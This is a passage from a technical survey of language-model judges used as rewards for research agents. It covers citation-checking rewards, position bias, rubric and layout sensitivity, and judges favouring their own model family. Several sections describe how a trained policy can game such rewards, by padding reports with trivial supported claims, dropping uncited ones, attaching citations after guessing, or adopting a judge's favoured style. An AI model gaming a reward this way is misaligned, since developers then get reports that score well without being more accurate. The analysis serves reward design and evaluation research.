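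Checking claims in groups was cheaper and more accurate. With one claim per call, GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 87% and cost $12.84 per 1,000 claims. With 20 claims per call, F1 rose to 92% and the cost fell to $3.46. Giving the judge only selected excerpts from each source cut the cost further, to $0.95, but lowered F1 to 87%.

A complete evaluation in *DEER*, including the quality grades, costs about $0.50 to $1.00 per report. At that price, the 122,000 grades in the earlier estimate of a training run would cost $61,000 to $122,000, compared with $16,000 for RACE. That is expensive for a reward that may stop helping partway through training, as DR Tulu's citation reward did.

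### Adding citations to the reward

A developer has to decide how supported citations should count alongside the rest of the reward. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, worked with search questions that have a short, known answer but require several connected facts. A language model splits each question into single facts in advance. An answer gets credit for a fact only if it passes three tests:

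1. The answer names the people, places or things involved.
2. The cited pages, as the agent saw them during its search, support the fact.
3. The fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The third test prevents the agent from earning credit for true but unrelated facts. The judge also considers at most 20 cited pages, so the agent can't raise its score by citing everything it found.

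Their algorithm, C-GRPO, combines this score with the usual reward for a correct answer:

$$R=(1-\alpha)R_o+\alpha R_o\hat{R}_r$$

Here $R_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\hat{R}_r$ is the share of facts that passed, divided by the highest share in the group, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. If the attempt with the highest share in a group has a correct answer, it earns 1. A correct attempt with half that share earns 0.85, and a wrong answer earns nothing, however good its citations. When every attempt is correct, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal, but C-GRPO can still favour the better-supported attempts.

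Zhang and colleagues improved a 30-billion-parameter model's results on all four of their search benchmarks. When the model could use up to 128,000 tokens per question, its average score was 37.6 before reinforcement learning, 37.0 after ordinary GRPO and 43.0 after C-GRPO. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, C-GRPO led GRPO by only 2.6 points. Training that gave partial credit for finding the right names, without checking citations, produced an average of 38.4 at the larger limit. Rewarding evidence seems to have made the agent better at finding answers, too.

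These benchmarks test short answers, so they don't show how many of a report's claims have support. Zhang and colleagues found that the agents also did well on open-ended research tasks, but the method can't be applied directly to training on those tasks because, without a known answer, there is no $R_o$ to stop the policy from earning credit for a well-cited but wrong conclusion.

*MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical question-answering agent that gets its reward for a correct answer only if the evidence it cites supports its claims. This stops it from guessing the answer and attaching a citation afterwards. The paper warns that rewarding only correctness or only support encourages shortcuts, such as retrieving too little so that there is less to justify, or retrieving so much that something is bound to support the claims.

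### Validating a report claim by claim

Thomson Reuters uses a claim-by-claim check to train models for legal, tax and news research. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) leaves correctness out of its rubrics for reasoning because "a judge without retrieval cannot reliably verify correctness". For research reports, a separate factuality reward covers correctness.

A judge breaks each paragraph into short claims that make sense on their own and compares each claim with the documents cited in that paragraph. If the documents don't support a claim, another judge decides whether it follows from claims that have already passed. This second check matters for analysis because a good conclusion may not appear in any of the sources. Each claim gets one of five weights, and the reward is the average of these weights.

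| Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supported, or follows from supported claims | 1.0 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 |
| No supporting citation | 0.1 |
| Cited source is irrelevant | 0.05 |
| Cited source contradicts the claim | 0 |

An irrelevant citation scores lower than no citation, which discourages citations added for show. However, averaging the scores of all claims can reward omission and padding. A report with six supported claims, two partly supported, one uncited and one contradicted scores 0.71. Deleting the uncited claim raises the score to 0.78, even if the claim is true and important. Adding ten trivial but supported claims to the original report raises it to 0.86. Chen and colleagues limit such padding with separate rewards for relevance, including one that grades every sentence.

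The process takes several judge calls per report, so to save money the developers extract the claims once and reuse them for several rewards, check claims in batches and keep local copies of documents. Before training, they also test each judge by having it score the same answers repeatedly. If its scores for one answer vary about as much as its scores for different answers, they change the prompt or the model. This test catches inconsistent judges, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time would pass.

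The published results don't isolate the effect of the factuality reward. Only the smaller of the two Thomson models received it in the stage of training that rewards whole reports. That model's score on factuality tests rose from 58.8 to 61.1, while the larger model's fell from 76.2 to 73.7. These changes would be expected if the reward helped, but the models had different starting points and training included many other rewards. Both models improved on research tasks in all three fields, so the factuality reward can't be the only cause of those gains.

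### What citation checks miss

A citation check can pass a claim whose source is unreliable. *Time to REFLECT* describes a report on video-editing software that gave Adobe Premiere Pro a market share of about 35%, Final Cut Pro 25% and DaVinci Resolve 15%. The sources were mostly market overviews and product reviews, with little sign of where such exact figures came from. If one of those pages contains the number, FACT counts the claim as supported. *DEER* scores the quality and diversity of sources separately, which at least exposes this weakness.

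A report can also mislead while citing a real and reliable source if it leaves out the source's qualifications. *LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a legal report may omit the conditions that limit a ruling or cite the ruling for a stronger claim than it supports. A model judge that looks for matching facts may miss this, particularly if it reads only an excerpt. *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search and research systems, therefore also scores how confident each statement sounds.

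Omitted evidence is harder to detect, because a citation check covers only the claims in the report. In another case from *Time to REFLECT*, an agent investigated whether the gene p53 regulates the gene myc in fruit flies. It found an experiment in which extra p53 didn't appear to change the level of myc, but its final answer gave only a broad conclusion and left the experiment out. A judge would need the search record to notice this. If the agent had never found the experiment, only an expert's checklist or a fresh search could reveal the gap.

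Finally, a report can draw a bad conclusion from well-supported facts. Suppose reliable sources show that several of Lew Grade's films lost money and that he later lost control of his company. Those facts alone don't show that the losses caused him to lose control. Thomson's second judge is meant to catch such leaps, but it has no source to compare the argument with, so it has to rely on its own reading. In REFLECT, even the best judge missed about a third of the contradictions and gaps in reasoning when reading whole reports.

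## Does the order or form of the comparison change the verdict?

Both the order and the form of the comparison can change the verdict. Language models pick the better of two research reports much more often when they compare the reports directly than when they grade each one separately. But in direct comparisons, many judges tend to favour a report because of its position, whether first or second.

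### Comparing reports and grading them separately

The main evidence on research reports comes from *DeepResearch RewardBench*, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026. Its 331 test items contain 866 reports, in 160 pairs, 138 groups of three and 33 groups of four. The reports in each item answer the same question, taken from *DeepResearch Bench* or *ResearcherBench*, and a judge has to pick the best one or rank them all.

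The correct order comes from the two source benchmarks' scoring methods, RACE and a checklist marked by o3-mini. Liu and colleagues kept a RACE item only if at least three of its four dimensions gave the same order as the total scores, and a checklist item only if another judge, Kimi K2 Thinking, supported o3-mini's order. Reports in an item also had to be within 10% of each other in length, not counting links, so that a judge couldn't succeed by picking the longest. Three annotators who had or were studying for doctorates then ranked the reports independently and discussed their disagreements. They agreed 63% of the time before the discussion and about 85% afterwards, and dropped items they couldn't settle.

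The 19 models tested were eight language models given a judging prompt, nine trained reward models, and two chat models whose preference training lets them also serve as reward models. The two chat models did worse than random guessing on pairs. The table shows seven of the other 17 models.

| Model | Best of two | Best of three | Best of four | Full order of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 91% | 81% | 31% |
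| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 81% | 85% | 79% | 61% |
| Kimi K2 | 88% | 80% | 67% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 60% | 58% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80% | 62% | 55% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (trained reward model) | 66% | 70% | 73% | 48% |
| Skywork-8B (trained reward model) | 68% | 67% | 67% | 30% |
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 25% | 4% |

The prompted judges' lead over trained reward models is less clear in larger groups than on pairs. GPT-4.1 was the best judge of pairs, but the 70-billion-parameter reward model beat it on all three harder tasks, probably because this kind of reward model scores one report at a time, while a prompted judge has to compare three or four long reports at once. However, there are only 33 groups of four, so each one changes a score by three percentage points.

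Liu and colleagues also asked prompted judges to grade each report separately, then ranked the reports by grade. This was less accurate than direct comparison, by an average of 24.8 points on pairs, 26.0 on groups of three and 28.4 on groups of four. On pairs, Qwen3 Instruct's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 52.5% and DeepSeek-V3's from 80.0% to 50.6%. The grades clustered on a few round numbers, most often 80 and 85, so reports of different quality often got the same grade.

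The benchmark counts such ties as wrong answers, although a tie does less harm in training than a reversed verdict. If Qwen3 tied on a third of the pairs, for example, it would have been right on 79% of the rest, almost as often as in direct comparison. The judges also graded without a detailed rubric. A rubric with 25 criteria spreads scores out more, so the gap is probably smaller for the rubric rewards that developers use.

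Direct comparison can also make a judge easier to distract. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested answers with irrelevant features that judges tend to favor. These features flipped about 35% of preferences in direct comparison, but only 9% with absolute scores. Coarse grades may explain part of this difference, since a judge that gives most answers 80 or 85 will overlook irrelevant differences as well as real ones. A more sensitive judge isn't necessarily safer to use in training, because the policy can learn to add whatever features the judge favors.

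### What the benchmark counts as an error

To find out why judges failed, Liu and colleagues examined 52 wrong verdicts by Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The verdicts came from 20 hand-picked items that at least two of the three models had misjudged.

| Reason for the wrong verdict | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds outside the rubric | 63.5% | Preferring newer sources when the rubric asked mainly for an explanation |
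| Missing or mistaken knowledge | 7.7% | Calling a real box-office record invented after misreading a Chinese unit |
| Overlooking poor sourcing | 7.7% | Preferring precise figures without references to a report with 40 references |
| Mistaking structure or length for depth | 7.7% | Preferring diagrams and code to a short report that cited the official specification |
| Other | 13.5% | Giving a verdict with no reasoning |

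The hand-picked cases seem fairly typical. When a language model sorted all the wrong verdicts from the three judges into the same categories, 61.5% fell into the first category.

That category is weaker evidence about the judges' ability than its size suggests, because the judges apparently never saw the rubric. In the example, the question was whether small models learn more from reinforcement learning or from distillation (training on a larger model's outputs). A third of the rubric's weight was for explaining why distillation works better. All three judges preferred a report with more recent sources and concrete test results, which is a reasonable choice without the rubric. The finding mainly supports giving the judge explicit criteria.

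In the example about structure, the report that the judge preferred was about four times as long as the other, so the benchmark includes at least one pair that violates the 10% limit.

A larger problem is that the benchmark partly measures agreement between judges, since other language models supplied the correct answers and the human checkers used the same rubrics. Liu and colleagues reply that neither Gemini 2.5 Pro nor o3-mini, which supplied those answers, was among the 19 models tested. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest average, is a smaller model from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison between direct judging and separate grading is probably more reliable than the absolute accuracies, because both methods were checked against the same answers.

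### Swapping the order

A judge has position bias if the order of the reports affects its verdict. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the reports, judges' accuracy changed by as much as 7 percentage points. When Du and colleagues swapped the positions of the target and the reference in RACE, agreement with experts fell from 71.33% to 69.56%.

These changes in accuracy can be much smaller than the number of verdicts that changed. If a swap makes 20 correct verdicts wrong and 20 wrong verdicts correct, accuracy stays the same. A better test is to show the judge each pair in both orders and count how often it contradicts itself by picking the same position twice.

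Chen and colleagues ran this test on two parts of LongJudgeBench, creative writing and medical reviews, using judges without rubrics. Neither part contains research agents' reports, and the texts are shorter, averaging about 3,500 and 4,800 tokens.

| Judge | Contradictory, creative writing | Contradictory, medical reviews | Agreement with people on stable creative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% | 57% |
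| Qwen3-32B, no thinking | 16.0% | 21.1% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% | 61% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 21.3% | 37.8% | 68% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% | 55% |

GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of creative writing pairs when the order of the texts was swapped. A judge that chose at random would do so on half the pairs, so GPT-4o-mini's verdicts depended more on position than on the texts.

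The last column is calculated from the published accuracies. When a judge contradicts itself, exactly one of its two verdicts matches the human choice, so the remaining correct verdicts must come from stable pairs, where it gave the same verdict both times. Kimi-K2.6 rarely contradicted itself but agreed with people on only 57% of its stable pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash contradicted itself on most pairs but agreed with people on 72% of its stable pairs. Choosing a judge by its contradiction rate alone may therefore not give the most accurate one.

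Position bias can be just as strong with short texts. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested judges on 1,200 pairs of summaries and found that, when they had to choose a winner, they contradicted themselves in 24 to 53% of cases, depending on the judge. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small models were inconsistent on 25 to 76% of answer pairs.

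The favoured position varies too. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17. The favoured position can also change between tasks for the same judge. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini compare reading passages for schools and, separately, student essays. When its verdicts on a pair conflicted, it chose the first text 97% of the time on the passages and 3% of the time on the essays. A developer therefore can't use the bias measured on one kind of text to correct verdicts on another.

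### Close pairs

Judges contradict themselves most often when two texts are similar in quality. On the reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 96% of the pairs that people had rated furthest apart, but on only 66% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little damage to a ranking. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength $\theta$ and sets the probability that text $i$ beats text $j$ at

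$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}$$

Reversing a verdict changes the log-probability of the result by the difference in the two texts' strengths, $|\theta_i-\theta_j|$, which is close to zero when they are about equally strong. Brocai and Becker's data fit this argument. Across 12 combinations of judge and text collection, the accuracy of the final ranking correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the most distant pairs and at 0.56 with consistency on all pairs. The second correlation could be chance in such a small sample.

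This is reassuring for a benchmark that ranks systems of very different quality, but less so for training, where most pairs are close in quality and GRPO gives full weight to which one ranks higher.

Position can also affect a verdict when there is a clear reason to prefer one text. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models chose between a piece of machine-learning research and a copy with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in one order but not in the other. In the order where they succeeded, the more capable models' explanations identified the flaw more than 86% of the time, so the order affected their verdicts even though they were able to find the flaw.

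### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to judge every pair in both orders. If the verdicts conflict, the developer can call the pair a tie. Zhang and colleagues instead have the judge score both reports each time and add up the scores. If the first position adds a bonus $b$ to a report's score $q$, the totals are

$$s_i=(q_i+b)+q_i=2q_i+b,\qquad s_j=q_j+(q_j+b)=2q_j+b$$

Each report gets the bonus once, which removes the bias completely only if the bonus is the same for both reports. The method doubles the number of calls to the judge.

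Another remedy, which adds no calls, is to choose the order at random. This turns a consistent preference for one position into random error, which is less harmful, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable.

In DeepConsult, a benchmark of business questions, a judge compares each report with a fixed baseline six times in random order, and the report wins if the judge prefers it at least four times (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *FS-Researcher*). This doesn't fully remove position bias, because random order often puts one report first in four or more trials. A judge that always chose the first report would still produce a win 34% of the time and a loss 34% of the time. Using each order exactly three times would turn all of these results into ties without adding comparisons.

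The next table compares the work needed to judge a group of eight reports. Comparing a pair takes one call but requires reading two reports, so the number of calls understates the work.

| Method | Calls to the judge | Reports read |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise scoring | 8 | 8 |
| Comparison with a fixed outside reference | 8 | 16 |
| Seeded tournament, one order | 14 | 28 |
| Seeded tournament, both orders | 28 | 56 |
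| Every pair, one order | 28 | 56 |
| Every pair, both orders | 56 | 112 |

Du and colleagues paid $0.13 for a RACE grade. At that price per call, grading eight reports separately costs about $1, while judging every pair in both orders costs about $7.30. The *DR Tulu* training run generated eight reports on each of roughly 61,000 visits to a question, so the totals would be about $63,000 and $444,000. Showing the judge all eight reports in one prompt would need only one call, but even the best judge in *DeepResearch RewardBench* put four reports in the right order only 61% of the time. Eight reports can also be shown in 40,320 different orders, which is too many to balance.

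Zhang and colleagues tested how much less an agent improves in training when the judge makes fewer comparisons. They trained a travel-planning agent with groups of eight attempts and measured how often its plans beat a baseline. The agent won 16.4% of the time before reinforcement learning and 32.9% after training in which the judge compared every pair of attempts. With their seeded tournament, it won 32.5% of the time. When the judge compared one attempt, the anchor, with each of the other seven, it made 7 comparisons and the agent won 27.8% of the time.

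The anchor method therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement with a quarter of the comparisons. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the judge never comparing two ordinary attempts directly, which makes it less able to tell them apart. These results are for travel plans, which are easier to check than research reports because they can be compared with a budget or a timetable.

### Fixed references and tournaments

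A fixed reference also limits the harm from position bias without extra calls. RACE always puts the target report in the same position, so any bonus for that position goes to every report in the group.

Suppose four reports earn totals of 7.5, 7.7, 7.9 and 8.1, and the reference earns 7.85. The RACE scores run from 0.489 to 0.508. If the target's position adds 0.4 to each of the four totals, the scores run from 0.502 to 0.520. All four scores are inflated, but the order is the same and the advantages change by less than 0.001. In this case, GRPO removes almost all of the position bias, as it does with constant leniency.

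The bonus may not be exactly constant. Swapping the positions in RACE lowered agreement with experts by 1.8 points, while a constant bonus would have left it unchanged. That drop is small enough to be noise, but position may also affect scores more when a target is close to the reference in quality. The bonus also cancels only if the judge gives numerical scores. If the judge outputs only whether the target beats the reference, a strong preference for the target's position could make all eight reports win, and the policy would learn nothing from the group.

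In a tournament, the bonus for being shown first doesn't cancel out, because only one report in each pairing gets it. Suppose the best report has a true quality of 0.66 and meets a report with 0.64 in the first round. If the weaker report is shown first and that adds 0.03 to its score, it wins by 0.67 to 0.66. In a knockout among eight, the best report can then finish no higher than fifth. Under Zhang and colleagues' rank-based reward, its advantage falls from +1.53 to −0.22 or lower, so training makes the policy slightly less likely to produce its best report.

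Comparing every pair in only one order can have a similar effect. A program that goes through the pairs in numerical order puts report 1 first in all seven of its comparisons and report 8 first in none. Randomising the order spreads the bonus more evenly, but only judging both orders ensures that each report gets it equally often. A tournament therefore needs both orders more than a fixed reference does, and takes closer to 28 calls than 14.

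### Rubric order, layout and wording

The order of the rubric can affect the result even in pointwise scoring, where the judge scores each report separately. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a fixed rubric order with scores balanced across different orders. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, the top-ranked answer changed for 21 to 38% of prompts. Using the same rubric order for every report may not remove the bias, because the effect varied from one answer to another. The study suggests shuffling the rubric at random, which takes little extra compute.

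Changing a text without changing its meaning can also affect its score. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on altered versions of texts and checked whether the scores matched the expected ones. The texts were student essays, which the judges graded from 1 to 6, and language model answers from HarmBench and FORTRESS, two safety tests that mostly call for a yes-or-no verdict. The table shows the average share of matching scores.

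| Change to the text | Essays | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical copy) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines between paragraphs | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

The results only weakly support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in layout affect judges' scores more than changes in wording. On the essays, the judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of identical copies, so the low figures for layout changes may be noise. Paraphrased essays received the expected score more often than identical copies did, which is hard to explain except by chance, as each test used only about ten texts. The pattern is reversed on FORTRESS, where paraphrasing harmed the judges' performance far more than layout changes did.

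Removing the web addresses from research reports seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues did this in their benchmark, the prompted judges' accuracy hardly changed.

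## Do judges favour writing by their own model family?

Some judges overrate their own writing and others underrate it, and the few tests on research reports have found small effects. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score text written by itself or its model family higher than the text deserves. It distorts training only if it favours some of the policy's reports over others, for example because they are written in a style like the judge's.

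### Separating bias from quality

A judge may grade its own text highly because that text is better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher than other models' work on a 7-point scale, but nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's work near the top.

Researchers therefore need an outside standard of quality, most directly a human rating. In *The Single-File Test* (2026), Gemini rated its own web pages higher overall in 11 experiments, and the human evaluator agreed in all 11. Using other judges as the standard is cheaper. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank a judge gave its own medical answer with the rank outside judges gave it. All eight judges favoured their own answers, the two GPT judges most of all. Claude Opus wrote the best answers overall but still ranked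 its own about one place higher than the outside judges did.

In *EduIllustrate* (2026), which tests illustrated lessons, a GPT-5 judge ranked GPT-5's work first and scored it 20.6% higher than did a Gemini judge, which ranked it last. With only two judges, it is impossible to tell whether GPT-5 was too generous or Gemini too harsh.

Computer-checked tasks avoid the need for a human or a second judge. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models judge yes-or-no criteria that a program could also check. They measured how often a judge passed work that had failed, and computed

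$$R=\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share for unrelated models' failures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two. On programming tests, GPT-5's ratio was 20. Its false passes were rare, since 97% of its verdicts were right, but they were far more common on its own code. The ratio stayed above 7 in the three hardest of four difficulty groups. One possible reason is that a model that misreads a problem when writing the code misreads it again when judging.

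Pombal and colleagues also tested medical conversations, using the majority vote of five judges as the standard. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high out of 100, and the small Gemma-4B scored itself 10.9 points too high. However, five of the 12 judges scored themselves too low, and the median judge scored itself only about half a point too high. Some of the 12 were also among the five judges that set the standard, which hides part of their bias.

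The evidence for family preference in these medical scores is weak. Larger Gemma judges overrated Gemma-4B by 3 to 4 points, but four judges from the Qwen and Llama families overrated it by 3 to 5 points. GPT-5 slightly underrated GPT-OSS, its closest relative in the test.

### Matched pairs

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 everyday prompts. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal in quality if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model then compared its own answer with other models' answers of equal quality, judging each pair in both orders.

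If $\rho$ is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, and $\rho_{\text{null}}$ is the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own, the bias is

$$\beta=\rho-\rho_{\text{null}}$$

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash | 74% | 43% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +0.226 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | 40% | 37% | +0.024 |
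| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. The two DeepSeek models behaved very differently, so developers should test the exact version they use as the training judge.

The baseline doesn't remove preferences for style, although Yang and colleagues designed it to. It counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave a stable verdict, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that likes bullet points and uses many of them would still choose itself more often than the baseline. The results also depend on how GPT-5 and Gemini rated the answers. If they overrated Claude's answers, Claude would look too critical of itself. Human experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the matching on about 80% of pairs in a deliberately difficult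 sample.

### Swapping the author labels

To remove differences in writing style, Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose 20 story elements from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections without knowing who had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. After a correction for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, the average bonus that judges gave their own selections was 0.003 points among the eight that used enough of the scale. But when the analysis let the effect vary by judge, it differed widely, with some judges favouring their own selections and others scoring them lower.

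A second experiment changed only the label shown to the judge, which described a selection as either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points out of 7, while the true author made almost no difference. A similar test used research proposals that one model had rewritten to make their style more uniform. There, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

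A training judge normally gets no author label, so bias caused by the label is easy to avoid. It could return if an agent is told to grade "your draft" before revising it. The blind experiment is less reassuring for research reports, because it removed the prose that a judge might recognise or prefer.

### Earlier explanations

The two main explanations for self-preference date from 2024. Panickssery and colleagues found that models better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Wataoka and colleagues attributed the effect to familiarity, since judges preferred text with low perplexity (text they could easily predict).

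Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity as an explanation for self-preference because models showed no overall preference for their own characteristic selections. But the models selected from a list of ready-made sentences, which is a weak test of whether a judge likes familiar prose. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity. Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' difficulty in assessing hard questions.

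### Tests on reports

*OPOR-Bench* (Yu, Xu et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 favour their own reports on public reactions to 463 crises, such as floods and industrial accidents. Five models wrote the reports from news articles and social media posts, and the two judges graded each report from 1 to 5 on 15 qualities. DeepSeek-V3 scored its own reports 0.03 points higher than other models' reports, and GPT-4o scored its own 0.02 points lower.

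These differences aren't adjusted for report quality, but the published scores allow a better comparison. The table averages each model's scores across the two ways it wrote its reports.

| Judge | DeepSeek-V3's reports | GPT-4o's reports | All five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.00 | 3.94 | 3.98 |
| GPT-4o | 3.63 | 3.61 | 3.63 |

Both judges preferred DeepSeek-V3's reports, by 0.06 and 0.02 points, so changing the judge moved the gap by only 0.04. The judges differed much more in how severely they scored. Yu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 gave an overall average of 4.02 and GPT-4o gave 3.62, slightly further apart than in the table.

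This is limited evidence about current research agents. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the writers received their sources instead of searching for them. The reports also had five fixed sections, which left less room for a recognisable style. DeepSeek-V3 was a poor judge of how reports described public opinion (its correlation with human experts was only 0.13), and a judge that can barely tell reports apart has little chance to show a preference.

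*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026) compared how Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3 scored the same 120 reports, which were based on text and images and came from six systems. All three judges put the same system first, and the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.714 to 0.943. A correlation of 0.943 means that one neighbouring pair changed places, while 0.714 requires several changes. If the judges had strongly favoured their own families, they would probably have picked different winners.

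Comparing judges' choices with human preferences would be more conclusive, but it requires large samples. In *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation method built on GPT-5.5 disagreed with people on only 11 of 80 report pairs, too few to show whether its errors favoured one model family.

### Gemini's three roles in RACE

The original *DeepResearch Bench* used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and a Gemini agent's reports as the references. That agent came first and led OpenAI's agent by 1.90 points. If the references averaged 7.5 out of 10, a bonus of about half a point on that scale for Gemini's writing could produce this lead between equally good reports.

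Gemini's lead over OpenAI grew to 2.14 points when the benchmark later switched to GPT-5.5 as the judge. The lead should have shrunk if each judge favoured its own family, which suggests that it did not come from self-preference. The benchmark also changed its code for cleaning reports at that time, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

The human scores also support Gemini's first place. If the experts had rated the Gemini and OpenAI agents equally, their scores could have correlated at most about 98% with RACE's published averages, but the reported correlation was 99.5%. This calculation assumes that the gap between the agents was similar on the 50 tasks in the expert study and on the full benchmark.

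The Gemini judge didn't favour every Gemini system either. Du and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with ordinary web search, and it scored 35.12, compared with 40.67 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search. But Claude could search several times, which may explain its lead.

None of this tests the effect of the references, because GPT-5.5 still compared every report with one written by Gemini's agent. It may have favoured reports with similar coverage or structure. Testing this would require new references from another system. The original paper shows how well its other three judges agreed with the experts, but not how they ranked the agents.

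Changing the judge can still reverse a narrow lead. On the *ResearcherBench* checklist, OpenAI's agent originally led Gemini's, but the Gemini and Claude judges both favoured Gemini's agent. The Claude judge's result is more informative because neither agent was from its own model family, but OpenAI's original lead was small enough to be noise.

### What changes in training

Self-preference affects training differently from how it affects benchmarks. All the reports in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so a bonus for that policy's whole model family cancels out, as any constant error would.

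A bonus for the judge's style doesn't cancel if some reports have more of that style than others. If the judge gives higher scores to reports that use short sections with headings and a summary after each one, and two of eight reports do, training pushes the policy towards that style until every report has it. This is an inference from how GRPO works, and none of the studies above measured it. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to make reward hacking start sooner, but they did not train a policy.

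If a policy learns the style its training judge favours, a benchmark with a judge from the same family would probably overstate the improvement, because that judge would reward the style too. A developer who trains with a Gemini judge should therefore also test the policy with a judge from another family and, if possible, with human readers.

A policy that judges itself may have less style to learn, since its reports already read like the judge's own writing. The greater danger is that the writer and judge make the same mistakes. If the model has wrongly learned that Lew Grade lost control of his company before a film's release, it may write this in a report and then accept it when judging. GPT-5's errors on its own code are consistent with this. Giving the judge the cited pages would help because its verdict would then depend less on what the model has already learned.

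A policy can also pick up a judge's tendencies through distillation, the common practice of training one model on another's output. Li and colleagues, cited by Pombal and colleagues, found that judges can favour models trained on the judges' own output. Choosing a judge from a different model family therefore doesn't guarantee that it is independent of the policy. Methods that train the writer and the judge together, such as SCORE, need an outside check for the same reason.

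### Panels and other remedies

One way to reduce self-preference is to combine judges from different families. If only one of three judges gives a style bonus, averaging their scores cuts the bonus to a third. In Pombal and colleagues' test on checkable instructions, a majority vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. The quality of the judges contributed more to the reduction than the number of families.

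Every judge on the panel should grade every report in a group. Assigning one judge to each report would save money, but differences in the judges' severity would then affect the advantages. In *OPOR-Bench*, the judges differed by about 0.4 points, twice the gap between the best and worst report writers when GPT-4o was the judge. At the $0.13 per grade that Du and colleagues paid, using three judges would raise the grading cost of the earlier training run from about $16,000 to about $48,000. A cheaper option is to train with one judge and use a panel only to check it.

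Changing the prompt can also reduce this bias. Yang and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice as the winner. This lowered self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 70%, while the other three improved by roughly 10 to 19% on average. Asking judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

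Some developers discard criteria on which judges disagree. *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro to screen 14,450 criteria for financial reports. It kept a criterion only if all three judges agreed on all ten reports for a question, which left about a quarter of the criteria. In a separate check of 3,436 verdicts on which the models were unanimous, three financial analysts were also unanimous on 2,867, and they contradicted the models on only 38 of those. Agreement among models is therefore a good sign for clear yes-or-no criteria, but it is weaker evidence for the other 569 verdicts, on which the analysts themselves disagreed.

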